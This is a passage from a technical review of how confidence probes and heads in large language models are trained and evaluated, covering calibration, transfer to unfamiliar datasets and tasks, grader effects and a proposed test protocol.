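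Dropout also hurt calibration on easy questions. For Phi-4 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the ECE of the after-answer probe rose from 0.008 to 0.181. Unlearning usually did less harm there but needs much more computation.

### Teaching an early estimate from a late one

Confidence estimates are usually more accurate when made after the answer, but making them beforehand takes less computation. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) uses post-answer estimates to train a model that estimates confidence before the answer. Kale first trains a linear probe to predict correctness from the hidden state after the answer. He then trains a second linear model to predict the probe's score t from the hidden state before the answer, by minimising the sum of (ĉ − t)², where ĉ is the second model's estimate. After training, only the second model has to run,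 and the system can skip the answer if ĉ is too low.

The table gives the average AUROC over five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

| Type of question | Early probe trained on correctness | Distilled early estimate | Probe after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

The early estimate can't contain information that only appears once the model has worked through the answer, so the gain more likely comes from using graded targets such as 0.7, which are less noisy than labels of 0 or 1. GrACE's graded targets have the same advantage.

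Kale reports that a distilled estimate trained on 25 examples beat an early probe trained on 25 correctness labels. The comparison favors distillation because the after-answer probe that supplied the targets was trained on the full training set. The method saves computation when the system is running, but it still requires labels. The estimates carried over to new datasets of the same type, with lower calibration error than ordinary early probes in all five models after 500 examples. Kale found no consistent benefit when moving between types, such as from facts to mathematics.

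### Signs of failed training

Nearly constant scores are easy to miss because they can produce a very low ECE. In the CALIBER experiments, the 30B model trained to give only an early confidence had an ECE of 0.023 on familiar mathematics problems, almost the lowest of all, but its AUROC was 0.508. A histogram of the scores would have shown that they barely varied. A milder case appears in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026), a study of speech recognition, where a trained module cut ECE from 1.75% to 0.43% but ranked errors worse than the softmax did, with an AUROC of 0.891 against 0.919.

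Training may lower a model's accuracy only on tasks it wasn't trained on. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned their mathematics model on 500 written analyses of uncertainty before reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on mathematics hardly changed, and on other subjects it was the best calibrated of their mathematics-trained models. But its accuracy on those subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the fine-tuning. Developers should therefore measure the accuracy of answers on unrelated tasks before and after training, and check for refusals and unusually short replies.

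A confidence output can also learn the grader's errors, because the loss is lowest when the output matches the probability that the grader will mark an answer right. Suppose a grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. For an answer with a 0.8 chance of being right, the loss is lowest at 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.73. If the grader's mistakes depend on style, for example because exact matching rejects a correct name in an unusual spelling, the head will learn to give answers in that style lower confidence. A test set labeled by the same grader can't reveal the problem, and UHead's tests had this weakness. A developer can look for it by having people grade a sample of the test answers and checking whether the head still outperforms sequence probability.

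## Testing far from the training data

A confidence output can do well on held-out questions from its training datasets and fail on other data. Kadavath and colleagues' trivia-trained P(IK) head ranked math word problems far less well than trivia, and CALIBER stayed overconfident on SimpleQA. An ordinary held-out test can't reveal this failure because its questions come from the same source as the training questions. One way to test for it is to keep the main model and the test questions fixed and train the confidence output on data that is progressively less similar to those questions.

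### ProbeDrift: five kinds of training data

Stacey and colleagues built ProbeDrift to run this test in the same way for many designs. They trained more than 2,000 probes, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with 1,800 training examples each in the main experiments. For a test on the science questions in SciQ, the examples came from one of five sources:

1. Matched: SciQ itself.
2. Leave-one-out: nine other datasets, including trivia, medical questions and news summaries, with 200 examples from each.
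3. One dataset, same task: MedQUAD, a set of medical questions.
4. Several datasets, different task: three summarisation datasets.
5. One dataset, different task: SamSum, which contains summaries of chat conversations.

SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA (questions about a passage) had short answers of about two words. PubmedQA (questions about biomedical research) and the news summary sets XSum and CNN/DailyMail had long answers of about 38 words. A program called AlignScore graded each answer from 0 to 1 by how well it agreed with a reference. The table shows the PRR for Llama's short answers, where 0 is chance and a negative value is worse than chance.

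| Confidence output | Matched | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| SAPLMA, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| UHead, one layer | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

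The best heads in the table beat sequence probability by only 0.06 on matched data and lost to it by much more on shifted data. Across both models and all four shifted settings, the only trained method that beat sequence probability on short answers was a hybrid that already included it, which scored 0.59 for Llama in the leave-one-out setting. A two-layer UHead scored 0.63 on matched data, the same as the one-layer version, and −0.36 in the last setting, so a developer who looked only at matched data would have had no reason to prefer either version.

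Sequence probability stays at 0.57 because it has no training data and the test questions never change. Its performance still varies with the kind of question. For Llama, it ranged from 0.45 on CoQA to 0.69 on TriviaQA.

The decline isn't steady either. The middle-layer SAPLMA had its worst average PRR after training on MedQUAD, a dataset with nominally the same task as the tests, and its scores varied widely, with 0.46 on TriviaQA and 0.03 on CoQA. Sharing a task is evidently a poor guide to how similar two datasets are. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings also differ in answer length, variety and difficulty, and that the test can't separate the effects of these differences.

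The results in the table come from single training runs, which are noisy under large shifts. The last-layer SAPLMA, trained on summaries, averaged −0.02 on SciQ over five runs, compared with −0.33 in the single run. Small differences between two trained heads are therefore weak evidence that one is better. Averaged over several datasets, the drop from matched to shifted data is much larger than this noise. More data of the same kind didn't reliably help. The middle-layer SAPLMA's PRR rose from 0.30 to 0.32 with four times as many training examples from a different task, but fell to 0.17 with twice as many.

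On long answers, nearly all methods scored close to chance. For Llama, the middle-layer SAPLMA scored 0.32 on matched data and between 0.03 and 0.12 on other data, while sequence probability scored −0.01. The best of eight other untrained methods reached 0.10. Without matched training data, none of the methods tested worked well on long answers.

### Layer, tokens and grader

Some design choices make little difference on matched data and a large one under shift. To compare signals fairly, Stacey and colleagues fed each one to the same small network. These are average PRRs for two models on SciQ, TriviaQA and PubmedQA:

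| Signal | Matched | Leave-one-out | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, middle layer | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Hidden state, last layer | 0.52 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| Attention to the previous token | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

In a wider comparison of six models, layers near the middle were also the most robust in all but Qwen 2.5 3B, where a later layer did better.

Averaging the hidden states over all the answer's tokens worked better than using only the last token's, especially when the training task differed from the test task. Across the six models, averaging scored 0.59 on matched data and 0.20 after training on a different task, while using the last token scored 0.57 and 0.08. The type of network mattered less. When UHead's one-layer transformer was given middle-layer hidden states instead of its usual signals, it scored 0.21 after training on a different task, close to SAPLMA's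 0.25. Much of UHead's weakness in ProbeDrift therefore seems to come from its usual input signals.

The choice of grader affected the results most for long answers. Stacey and colleagues repeated the PubmedQA test for Llama, using GPT-5's grades both to train the probe and to score it.

| Grader for training | Grader for the test | Matched | Leave-one-out | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
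| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

When GPT-5 labeled the answers for both training and testing, the probe kept roughly half of its performance under shift. When GPT-5 supplied the training labels and AlignScore the test labels, the probe did no better than chance even on matched data, so the two graders must disagree about which long answers are good. On 50 pairs of XSum summaries, GPT-5 agreed with a human reader somewhat more often than AlignScore did, but the difference was within the range of chance. The claim that heads fail on unfamiliar long answers is therefore less secure than the claim about short ones. The better figures have the same weakness as UHead's original tests, because one grader supplied both the training and test labels.

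### Backing off to sequence probability

If a trained head is best near its training data and sequence probability is best far from it, a system can try to switch between them. The hybrid back-off method (HBO) by Stacey and colleagues combines the middle-layer SAPLMA with sequence probability. It first measures the Mahalanobis distance of an input's hidden states from the training data, which is the distance from their centre adjusted for how much they vary in each direction. R is the share of training examples that are closer to the centre than the new input. The weights are then

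weight of sequence probability = min(1, R + 0.5)

weight of SAPLMA = 1 − weight of sequence probability

For an input farther out than 20% of the training examples, sequence probability gets a weight of 0.7 and SAPLMA gets 0.3. Once an input is farther out than half of them, SAPLMA has no influence. If familiar inputs have distances like those of the training examples, sequence probability gets seven eighths of the weight on average even for them.

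For short answers from Llama, HBO scored 0.66 on matched data and 0.61 in the leave-one-out setting, better than either of its parts. In the other three settings it scored 0.57, the same as sequence probability. With Gemma, it scored slightly below sequence probability in the leave-one-out setting (0.61 against 0.64). Far from the training data, the method keeps a bad head from lowering the score but adds no information beyond sequence probability.

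HBO also does poorly where sequence probability does. On long answers with matched training data, HBO scored 0.20 for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma, while SAPLMA scored 0.32 for both. HBO converts both of its scores to ranks within the whole test set before combining them, so a live system would need a stored set of reference answers to rank each new answer against. The result is also a rank, which a developer would have to calibrate before using it as a probability.

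### Why UHead looked robust in its own tests

Shelmanov and colleagues found that a UHead trained on biographies also worked on other subjects. Their test changed only the subject, while ProbeDrift changes the dataset, the length of the answers and often the task, which may explain why its results seem to contradict theirs.

The heads also differed slightly. The original UHead learned from tens of thousands of single claims, while Stacey and colleagues adapted it to score whole answers and trained it on 1,800. They tried larger training sets only with SAPLMA, so UHead may need far more data to transfer well. According to their survey, the original comparison also left out a probe on a middle layer, the strongest trained baseline in ProbeDrift.

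Both results can be right, since a head may work on a new subject and still fail on a new task. The survey suggests such disagreements are common. No two papers used the same combination of unfamiliar datasets, 54% tested only one type of shift, and 46% lacked a strong untrained baseline.

### Nineteen signals with the same probe

Designs for confidence heads usually differ in their signals, network and training data at once, so it is hard to tell which difference helps. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied these one at a time in *From Signals to Transfer*. They extracted 19 types of signal from frozen models and trained a linear probe on each. They used seven datasets in three formats: short answers (TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ and StrategyQA) and multiple choice (CommonsenseQA and ARC).

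The table shows the AUROC for six of the signals. The first column averages five models, while the other two cover only Qwen3 8B, so small differences between columns are not meaningful.

| Signal | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Hidden state, last token and last layer | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
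| Share of attention on the prompt (lookback ratio) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Attention to recent tokens | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Internal variance (three numbers) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Average probability of the top token | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Raw hidden states and attention weights performed best on familiar data and still performed fairly well on a different dataset, but they lost most of their advantage when the format changed. Internal variance reduces the network's state to three numbers. Two of them describe how much the average hidden state changes from layer to layer, in direction and in spread. The third is the entropy of the token probabilities, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Internal variance performed worse on familiar data, but its performance barely dropped when the format changed.

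Part of that stability may be luck, because the number that measures spread had an AUROC of only 0.53 on familiar data but 0.66 on new formats, and moving away from the training data should not improve a signal. Srey and colleagues explain that a linear probe on a single number can learn only a cut-off and whether high values indicate a right or wrong answer. Probes trained on different datasets sometimes learned opposite directions, and reversing the direction turns an AUROC of 0.35 into 0.65. With Gemma 3 12B, compressed signals were again more stable on the whole, but the ranking of the individual signals changed considerably.

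The last row of the table reports the average of the highest probability at each token, while the baseline from ProbeDrift multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. The study therefore doesn't show whether internal variance would have beaten sequence probability on a new format.

On familiar data, a probe's performance rose quickly up to about 128 to 256 labelled answers, and further labels brought only modest gains. Because a probe needs so few labels, a team can often label a few hundred answers from the intended use and train a new probe, which is safer than relying on an old one to transfer. Larger networks improved some of the weaker signals but generally made transfer worse.

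Even on familiar data, good ranking didn't guarantee good calibration. The probe on averaged hidden states had the highest AUROC but an ECE of 0.23, compared with 0.15 for internal variance. Each dataset had only about 200 test answers, which inflates ECE somewhat, but not enough to explain the probe's high ECE.

The probes' performance also depended on the prompt. They usually separated right from wrong answers less well when the prompt asked for one sentence of reasoning before the answer than when it asked for the answer alone, although the answers were no less accurate. Longer reasoning recovered some of the loss. On competition mathematics, where reasoning greatly improved Gemma's answers, it improved the probes' performance too. Developers should therefore also test probes on prompts that differ from those used in training.

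Srey and colleagues also compared automatic graders with a human on 100 answers per dataset. A language-model judge agreed with the human on 94% of the SciQ answers and 98% of the TriviaQA answers. AlignScore, with a cut-off of 0.5 for a right answer, agreed on only 60% and 87%. ProbeDrift used AlignScore's grades without a cut-off, which avoids some of these errors, but its results for short answers would be more convincing with a better grader. When Stacey and colleagues rescored the middle-layer SAPLMA with GPT-5, its PRR in the last setting rose from 0.32 to 0.45, and the decline from matched data was smaller but still clear.

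### From benchmark questions to open-ended text

Many developers have labelled benchmark questions but no labelled examples of the long texts their users ask for. Srey and colleagues tested whether benchmark questions are enough to train probes for long texts. They trained probes on about 7,000 answers from the seven datasets, then applied them to individual claims in texts about 500 people, places, works and events. The prompts and subjects came largely from Shelmanov and colleagues' UHead tests. For comparison, Srey and colleagues also trained probes on 256 claims from one set of biographies.

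These AUROCs are averages over eight sets of texts that neither kind of probe was trained on. Semantic entropy samples several answers, here five, and measures how much they differ in meaning.

| Confidence output | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden state, trained on biography claims | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Last hidden state, trained on benchmarks | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
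| Internal variance, trained on benchmarks | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Token entropy, untrained | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy, untrained | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Srey and colleagues conclude that benchmark-trained probes keep a useful signal and are a reasonable starting point when no labels from the target domain exist. The table supports a more modest reading, because token entropy alone matched or slightly outperformed the trained probe in all three models. Token entropy is one of the three inputs to internal variance, so the benchmark training apparently added nothing to that input. Even the best trained probe for each model was within about 0.01 of the best untrained method.

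The biography probes show that a small change in the inputs can make a confidence head less reliable. For Qwen3, the probe had an AUROC of 0.78 on new claims from its own set of biographies and 0.65 on a second set with different people and prompt wording. Most of the decline therefore occurred before the probe was tested on other topics. Some of it may come from the labels, because the grader checked claims in the first set against reference articles but had none for the other sets.

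In another test, a different model read the finished text and supplied the signals. When the smaller Qwen3 4B read Qwen3 8B's texts, the benchmark-trained probe on internal variance scored 0.69, compared with 0.68 for the writer's own signals. On Gemma's texts, the probe also scored higher with Qwen3 4B's signals than with Gemma's own (0.63 against 0.59). Gemma's signals were less useful on Qwen3's texts, scoring 0.64. Users of a closed model could try this approach, since it needs only the model's text.

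### Code in a new language

Programs are a useful test case because a test suite can grade them without a language-model judge. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write up to ten programs for each problem, then asked each model whether its own programs were correct. A confidence output can predict either whether the program works or whether the model's verdict on it is right. For example, if the model rejects a faulty program, its verdict is right even though the program is wrong.

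They trained linear probes on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on another, with different problems in the training and test sets. When the task is to predict whether the program works, the untrained baseline is the probability the model gives to "Yes". When the task is to predict whether the model's own verdict is right, the baseline is the probability it gives to that verdict. The table gives AUROCs.

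| Prediction and signal | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program works, untrained | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Program works, probe | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Verdict is right, untrained | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Verdict is right, probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Verdict is right, value probe | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

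In a new language, the probe's lead over the baseline almost disappeared for working programs. It kept some of its lead for verdicts, mainly because the baseline was so poor. A new language is a fairly small shift, since all three languages drew on the same pool of competition problems. Results between benchmarks were more like those in ProbeDrift. When Campos and colleagues trained the Qwen3-Coder probe on BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, and tested it on the competition problems, it predicted working programs with an AUROC of 0.70, against 0.82 for the baseline. When they trained on the competition problems and tested on BigCodeBench, the probe matched the baseline for working programs, but the probe for verdicts fell to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

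The value probe reads only the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. To find this part, the researchers copied pieces of the hidden state from one judgement into another and learned which six dimensions made the model's answer switch. For Qwen3-Coder's verdicts in a new language, the value probe scored 0.04 higher on average than the best method that doesn't isolate this part, and probes on six random dimensions did much worse. The value probe had no advantage for gpt-oss, so the method is promising but unproven.

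The AUROCs in the table also overstate how well the probes judge individual programs. They compare programs from different problems, so a probe can score well just by detecting hard problems. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs for the same problem, the AUROCs for predicting which programs worked in a new language were just 0.58 to 0.64. For Qwen3-Coder in a familiar language, a probe applied before the model had written any code reached 0.89, as good as one applied to the finished program. A developer can use such a probe to decide which problems need tests, but it helps little in choosing the best of ten programs for the same problem.

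### Language-model judges: a favourable case

The most encouraging results on calibration come from language models used as judges, which compare two responses and choose the better one. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes with squared error on 4,000 comparisons to predict whether a judge's choice was right. The probes read a middle layer at the last token. The researchers tested them on two unseen benchmarks, JudgeBench and RewardBench.

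In the table, "stated" is the confidence the judge gave in words. "Constant" is the approximate ECE if the judge's confidence always equaled its average accuracy on the types of comparison used in training. It is calculated here from the published accuracies.

| Judge and test | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, JudgeBench | 55% | 0.188 | 0.119 | 0.02 |
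| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 64% | 0.145 | 0.077 | 0.01 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 80% | 0.107 | 0.059 | 0.07 |
| Llama 8B, RewardBench | 74% | 0.038 | 0.145 | 0.17 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 89% | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 94% | 0.027 | 0.106 | 0.21 |

On JudgeBench, the probes were clearly better calibrated than the stated confidence. This is limited evidence of robustness, because the judges were about as accurate there as on the training comparisons, and for the two Llama judges, giving every verdict the same confidence would have been even better calibrated. The probes were also poor at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.52 for Llama 8B, which is barely better than chance, and 0.58 and 0.71 for the other two judges.

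RewardBench was easier, and the probes were underconfident on it. Their ECE was still lower than the constant's for all three judges, so their confidence did rise on the easier comparisons, but not enough. The judges' stated confidence was the best calibrated, because it was always high and the judges were nearly always right.

Radharapu and colleagues argue that such caution suits uses where a confident mistake has serious consequences. But the caution depends on the new data being easier than the training data. A probe whose scores stay close to its training accuracy would be overconfident on harder data. The choice of loss involved the same trade-off. In separate runs with Llama 70B, replacing squared error with cross-entropy lowered the ECE on RewardBench from 0.120 to 0.065 but raised it on JudgeBench from 0.062 to 0.218.

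### A test protocol

A developer can combine the lessons of these studies into one test:

1. **Fix everything first.** Choose the layer, the calibration rule and the threshold on familiar data, and don't adjust them after seeing the unfamiliar results.
2. **Include simple baselines.** Compare the head with sequence probability, with a small network on middle-layer hidden states averaged over the answer, and with a constant equal to the accuracy on familiar data.
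3. **Test a near shift and a far one.** Leave out one dataset at a time, then train only on a different task. Stacey and colleagues released their data splits, along with a smaller version that uses three test sets. Add a few hundred labelled examples from the intended use.
4. **Report short and long answers separately.** Success on two-word answers says almost nothing about paragraphs.
5. **Measure calibration and discrimination on every dataset.** Report the Brier score or ECE together with AUROC or PRR. If the system will choose between several answers to one question, measure the ranking within each question too.
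6. **Check the grader on the new data.** Have people grade a sample. In Srey and colleagues' check of 104 claims about books, one language-model judge marked every claim as true, so they used a different judge for the open-ended texts.
7. **Count the errors and repeat the training.** Gemma's texts about books contained 637 claims, but only about 29 were wrong, which left a standard error of about 0.05 on each AUROC. A score of 0.60 on such a set is compatible with guessing. Train the head at least five times with different random seeds, and report the spread as well as the average.

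## Why learned confidence fails on unfamiliar inputs

Training adjusts a confidence head until its scores fit the labelled examples, but many heads can fit the same examples equally well. These heads may give very different scores on kinds of input that the examples didn't include.

### A toy case

Suppose a head computes a confidence from two features of a hidden state, and in the training data the features are always both 1 or both −1. The model's answers are right 98% of the time when both are 1 and 2% of the time when both are −1. The head multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−x)). It fits these data whenever its two weights add up to 4.

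| Weights | Confidence at (1, 1) | Confidence at (−1, −1) | Confidence at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 98% | 2% | 98% |
| (2, 2) | 98% | 2% | 50% |
| (0, 4) | 98% | 2% | 2% |

All three heads have the same training loss and would get the same results on any held-out test from the same source. More examples of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them either. Because the two features are equal in every training example, each gradient step adds the same amount to both weights and never changes the difference between them. The score at (1, −1) depends only on that difference, so the random starting weights determine it.

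Developers often add a penalty for large weights, which leads to the head with weights (2, 2). Its 50% confidence is a reasonable hedge, but it comes from the penalty and would be the same whichever feature indicates a right answer. Only examples in which the features disagree can show which one does. The distance argument behind SNGP starts from the same gap in the data, and SNGP is designed to report uncertainty there.

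*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes a very similar failure in real probes. Linear probes learned to separate true from false statements using only sentences without "not". Probes on layers 4 to 10 separated such sentences almost perfectly, but they ranked negated sentences almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. Early layers may mainly encode whether the words in a sentence belong together. "Paris" and "France" belong together in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first sentence is true. Probes on middle layers handled the negated sentences well.

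### What ten models learned about themselves

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated which signals a trained confidence output uses. They trained ten open models, with 3 to about 14 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered science (MMLU-Pro), medicine (MedMCQA) and arithmetic. Science and arithmetic each had four-option and ten-option versions, making five datasets in total. The researchers reserved whole topics for testing, such as ophthalmology in medicine and philosophy in science.

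The models answered without written reasoning, so the researchers could read the probability of every option from a single pass. Accuracy on a question is the probability of the correct option, which is the same quantity as Yang and colleagues' μ. Output consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option is right:

consistency = 1 − entropy of the option probabilities / log(number of options)

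Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

Yax and colleagues read confidence from a linear probe on the last layer, which they trained together with LoRA adapters to match the original model's accuracy, using squared error. On the held-out topics, the probe's scores had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, compared with 0.04 for the confidence that the untrained models stated in words. The comparison changed both the training and the way confidence was read, so some of the improvement may come from using a probe instead of a number in the model's text.

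For Qwen3.5-9B on held-out medical topics, plotting the trained confidence scores against accuracy for each question produces a U shape. Confidence was close to accuracy on questions the model answered correctly with high probability, and slightly too low on questions of intermediate accuracy. It was far too high on many questions where accuracy was near zero because the model reliably chose the same wrong option. Confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of guessing. The same scores lie almost on a straight line when plotted against consistency, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for accuracy.

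A confidence head trained with squared error to predict accuracy can still give wrong answers high scores, because at best it predicts the average accuracy of the questions it cannot distinguish. A competent model is right on most of the questions it answers consistently, so a head that detects only consistency gives consistent errors the same high score as consistent correct answers.

In arithmetic, by contrast, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence on the held-out problems correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The held-out category was multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training set contained addition and subtraction of one-digit numbers as well as multiplication by larger numbers. The test problems were therefore very similar to the training problems, whereas ophthalmology is not as similar to any of the other medical topics.

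To check this explanation, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all five datasets. They subtracted confidence's correlation with consistency from its correlation with accuracy, so a positive number in the table means that confidence followed accuracy more closely than it followed consistency. They also repeated the training with a probe in the middle of the network.

| Training data | Test data | Last-layer probe | Middle-layer probe |
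|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Held-out arithmetic | +0.23 | +0.01 |
| Arithmetic | Science and medicine | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| Science or medicine | All five datasets | −0.13 | −0.13 |

The confidence of the same arithmetic-trained models tracked accuracy on arithmetic and consistency on everything else. The link to consistency also appeared in the middle of the network, so it can't come only from the output layer, where the option probabilities are computed.

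The same pattern held for individual questions. Yax and colleagues used an embedding model, which gives similar texts similar vectors, to measure how far each of 38,581 test questions was from its 100 nearest training questions. They then compared the gap between confidence and accuracy with the gap between confidence and consistency. The farther a question was from the training data, the closer confidence tended to be to consistency (r = 0.49), with distance accounting for about a quarter of the variation. Part of this trend may reflect a difference between arithmetic and the other subjects rather than a gradual effect of distance.

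With the middle-layer probe, the distance trend nearly disappeared (r = 0.07), because confidence followed consistency at almost every distance. The average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55. In ProbeDrift, middle layers were the safer choice for heads that read a finished answer. The best layer may therefore depend on whether the head reads the question or the answer.

Yax and colleagues describe the two signals as two kinds of self-knowledge. Following consistency is "first-person" because the model draws on its own state, namely how concentrated its beliefs about the options are. That state exists for any question, so the skill carries over to new subjects. Following accuracy is "third-person" because the model learns its record on particular topics, as an outside observer could by watching it answer. That record is little help on a topic the model hasn't been tested on. The order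 of learning fits this account. Confidence came to follow consistency early in training, and later matched accuracy almost perfectly on the science and medical training questions, but not on the held-out topics.

Confidence that models state in words shows a similar pattern. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that stated confidence corresponded better to whether a model would commit to an answer or opt out than to whether the answer was right.

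The ten models are small by current standards, and all ran with their weights compressed to 4 bits. Larger models, or models that reason before answering, might show a different balance. The confidence output received only the question and its options, so the experiment doesn't cover heads that take a finished answer as input.

### Do different tasks need different heads?

A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and its score rises as a hidden state moves in that direction. If the same direction indicated correctness in every task, a probe trained on trivia should also work on mathematics. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) tested this with probes for seven datasets covering factual questions, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics.

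The researchers compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs were below 0.5. The highest value, above 0.7, was for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of general factual questions, and probes also transferred well between them. Across all pairs, similarity correlated at 0.59 with how well a probe transferred. When the researchers forced each probe to use only a few dimensions of the hidden state, most pairs shared less than 15% of those dimensions.

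Even probes trained on six of the datasets did much worse on the seventh than probes trained on it directly. A larger network with 16 specialised probes and a gate to choose between them did no better than a single linear probe. But a probe trained on all seven datasets did nearly as well as probes trained on each one separately, so a single direction can work for many tasks if the training data includes them all.

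Low cosine similarity is weaker evidence of separate signals than it seems. In the toy case, the weights (4, 0) and (0, 4) are perpendicular, yet the two heads give the same score to every training example. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore used a similarity measure that gives more weight to directions in which the test data vary. For the two toy heads, this measure is 1 on inputs where the features agree and −1 on inputs where they disagree. On real probes, it predicted transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity.

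Ying and colleagues conclude that general and task-specific directions coexist. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on one of five kinds of statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. It failed on answers the model had changed to agree with a user, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on all the data together did well on every kind. Two tasks can therefore share a direction even if a probe transfers poorly between them, because training on one task may fail to find it.

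This result is encouraging for broader training, but the successful probe was trained on examples from every domain on which it was tested. Azizian and colleagues' six-dataset probes failed on the harder problem of a new domain. Ying and colleagues' data also consisted of true and false statements and deliberate lies. An honest mistake may look different inside a model from a falsehood that the model can recognise.

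The form of the answer matters as well as the subject. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) learned a direction from 50 multiple-choice science questions, then used it to choose one of five answers a model had written to each TriviaQA question. The chosen answer was right 35.3% of the time, slightly less often than the model's ordinary single answer (36.0%). Perfect choices would have reached 46.7%.

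### Separating uncertainty from error

Even if a head mostly picks up uncertainty, a separate signal of error might exist elsewhere in the hidden state. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for one with sparse autoencoders. These networks rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands, ideally each with a simple meaning.

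Patel and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on MMLU questions and kept the quarter with the lowest entropy (confident) and the quarter with the highest (uncertain). They used confident right answers as the baseline. Features more active than the baseline on uncertain right answers indicate uncertainty, those more active on confident wrong answers indicate error, and those more active on both are mixed.

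| Llama 3.1 8B features | Number found | Use in predicting correctness | Effect of switching them off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | Weaker than the best mixed features | Accuracy fell by up to 10.2 points |
| Error only | 255 | Near chance in every layer | Average change of −0.03 points |
| Mixed | 102 | AUROC of 0.787 from three features | Accuracy rose by 1.1 points for a selected 55 |

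The entropy of the option probabilities alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.805, slightly better than the best three features. This comparison doesn't show whether the features would improve a prediction that already used entropy. Switching off mixed features brought a gain, but it also made the model far more overconfident. Average entropy fell from 0.824 to 0.205, a level that would result if the top option had a probability above 0.95 on every question, yet accuracy was only 63%.

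The prediction test covered all questions, including the many on which uncertainty is a good clue, so the error features' poor results are only weak evidence that hidden states contain little about errors beyond uncertainty. A test on confident answers alone would better show whether these features can detect confident mistakes. Some of the 255 features are probably chance findings, because the researchers tested thousands without correcting for the number of tests. When they split the questions at the median entropy instead, only 7.5% of the error features stayed in that category.

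The signal may also be spread across too many features for any single one to capture it well. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 small, a very small model from 2019, no single feature explained more than 6% of the variation in correctness, while a linear probe on the whole hidden state explained over 35%.

### Can a head detect a confident error?

These results may mean that a firmly held error can't be detected from inside the model, since a model may learn a falsehood the same way it learns a fact. Yax and colleagues argue that a model has access only to its own beliefs, so consistency with those beliefs may be its best available estimate of correctness. They also argue informally that a finite system can't store a complete description of the limits of its knowledge, since the description would have to cover itself. That rules out a perfect confidence output, but a useful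 one requires much less than a complete description.

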